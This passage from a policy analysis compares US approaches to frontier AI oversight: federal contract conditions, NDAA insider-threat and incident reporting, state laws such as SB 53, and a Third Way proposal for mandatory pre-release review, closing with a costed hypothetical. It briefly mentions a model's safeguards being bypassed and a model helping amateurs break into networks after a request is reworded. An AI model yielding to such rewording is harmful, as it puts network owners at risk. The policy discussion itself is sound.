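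The $100 million threshold also needs a definition. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI developers were worth "up to" $200 million each, so a rule based on the maximum would cover those developers, while one based on actual spending might not. The rules would need to specify whether they cover a developer whose model reaches the Pentagon only through a cloud company.

These duties were not law in early December 2026. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described bipartisan language in the annual defence authorization bill that would make the government's AI contractors report potential insider threats. But the Senate Armed Services Committee listed no such duty among the AI provisions in its June summary of the bill. A summary can omit a provision, and senators can add one later, so its absence there doesn't settle whether the language will survive.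 According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version by mid-October, and Congress still had to agree on one text.

Both chambers have considered other kinds of AI incident reporting. The Senate committee's version would create a central Pentagon repository for incidents. A House Armed Services Committee panel proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes it as covering those within the department. Such a programme could record a chatbot giving a soldier bad directions, but it might miss the theft of weights from the developer's data centre. The definitions in another Senate bill, S. 4656, include attempts to take model weights and credible evidence of such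 attempts. Reports of these could warn the government before a thief succeeds.

### Conditions set by states

States can also set conditions as buyers. Texas, for example, uses TX-RAMP to set data security requirements for individual products, but the program doesn't test how an AI model behaves.

California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers whether or not those states buy anything from them. The laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that they don't guarantee the frameworks are adequate.

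A state agency could build on such a law cheaply by asking bidders for their published framework and evidence that they follow it. The developer would already have written the framework, so most of the extra cost would be for the evidence. Several states could also agree to accept the same outside audit.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that, because SB 53 is already in force, Congress could remove working rules years before the federal tests are ready. A state could still choose what it buys unless Congress also took away that choice.

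### Review before any release

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the most powerful models should need clearance before release in the United States. A model that failed would stay off the market, although decisions would be time-limited and reversible where possible. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which had not become law by 4 December, would also require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

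Sexton's plan would require any developer to show that each frontier model is safe before releasing it. CAISI or licensed private verifiers would check the model, and failure would block its release.

Sexton sees drawbacks in both government and private reviewers. CAISI could use classified information, but its $15 million budget is too small, and he wants it to have at least $100 million a year. A government reviewer could also be slow or give in to political pressure. Private verifiers might be faster, but the developers would pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have such verifiers report imminent dangers to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict a model. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether the public should get it.

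His best evidence for a formal system is that the government already blocks models even though it doesn't have one. On 12 June 2026, an export control order effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also argued in a letter that evaluating frontier models ultimately requires a statutory framework. Officials could still use a law to punish a developer they dislike, so it would need clear criteria and quick access to the courts.

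A procurement rule can't stop a developer that never sells to agencies or is willing to lose their business. A law governing model releases could at least stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, although it could not recall copies people have already downloaded abroad.

Both approaches can miss models that a developer uses only internally. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so neither a purchase nor a public release would have triggered a review. Catching that kind of danger would require either a law that covers internal use, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August, or government contracts that impose company-wide duties.

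### One developer under two designs

Suppose a developer expects $40 million a year in profit from federal contracts for the next three years. Before it releases a new model, evaluators find that simply rewording a request gets the model to help amateurs break into company networks. Fixing this would take three months, and the delay would cost the developer $200 million in profit from private customers. These figures are invented.

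Under the contract condition that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May, the developer would lose $120 million in federal profit if it didn't fix the flaw. The fix would cost $200 million, so the developer releases the model on time and gives up the contracts. Agencies avoid the flawed model, but private customers and criminals get it. If the fix took only a month and cost about $67 million, the developer would make it, and every customer would get the safer model.

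Under Third Way's design, the developer can't release the model until it fixes the flaw, even if the delay costs $200 million, and regardless of the size of its federal contracts.

Suppose instead that the evaluators were wrong and the model was safe. Under the contract condition, the developer again releases it on time but loses up to $120 million in federal profit. Under mandatory review, the developer loses up to $200 million, and hospitals and security teams wait up to three months for a model they could have used safely. Mandatory review therefore needs more reliable tests and a faster appeal than the contract condition does.

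While the developer works on the fix, an employee copies the model's weights and sells them. The government would not necessarily learn of the theft under either design, because both call for reviewing the model's behaviour before release. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, a developer with a large enough Pentagon contract would have to report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it.
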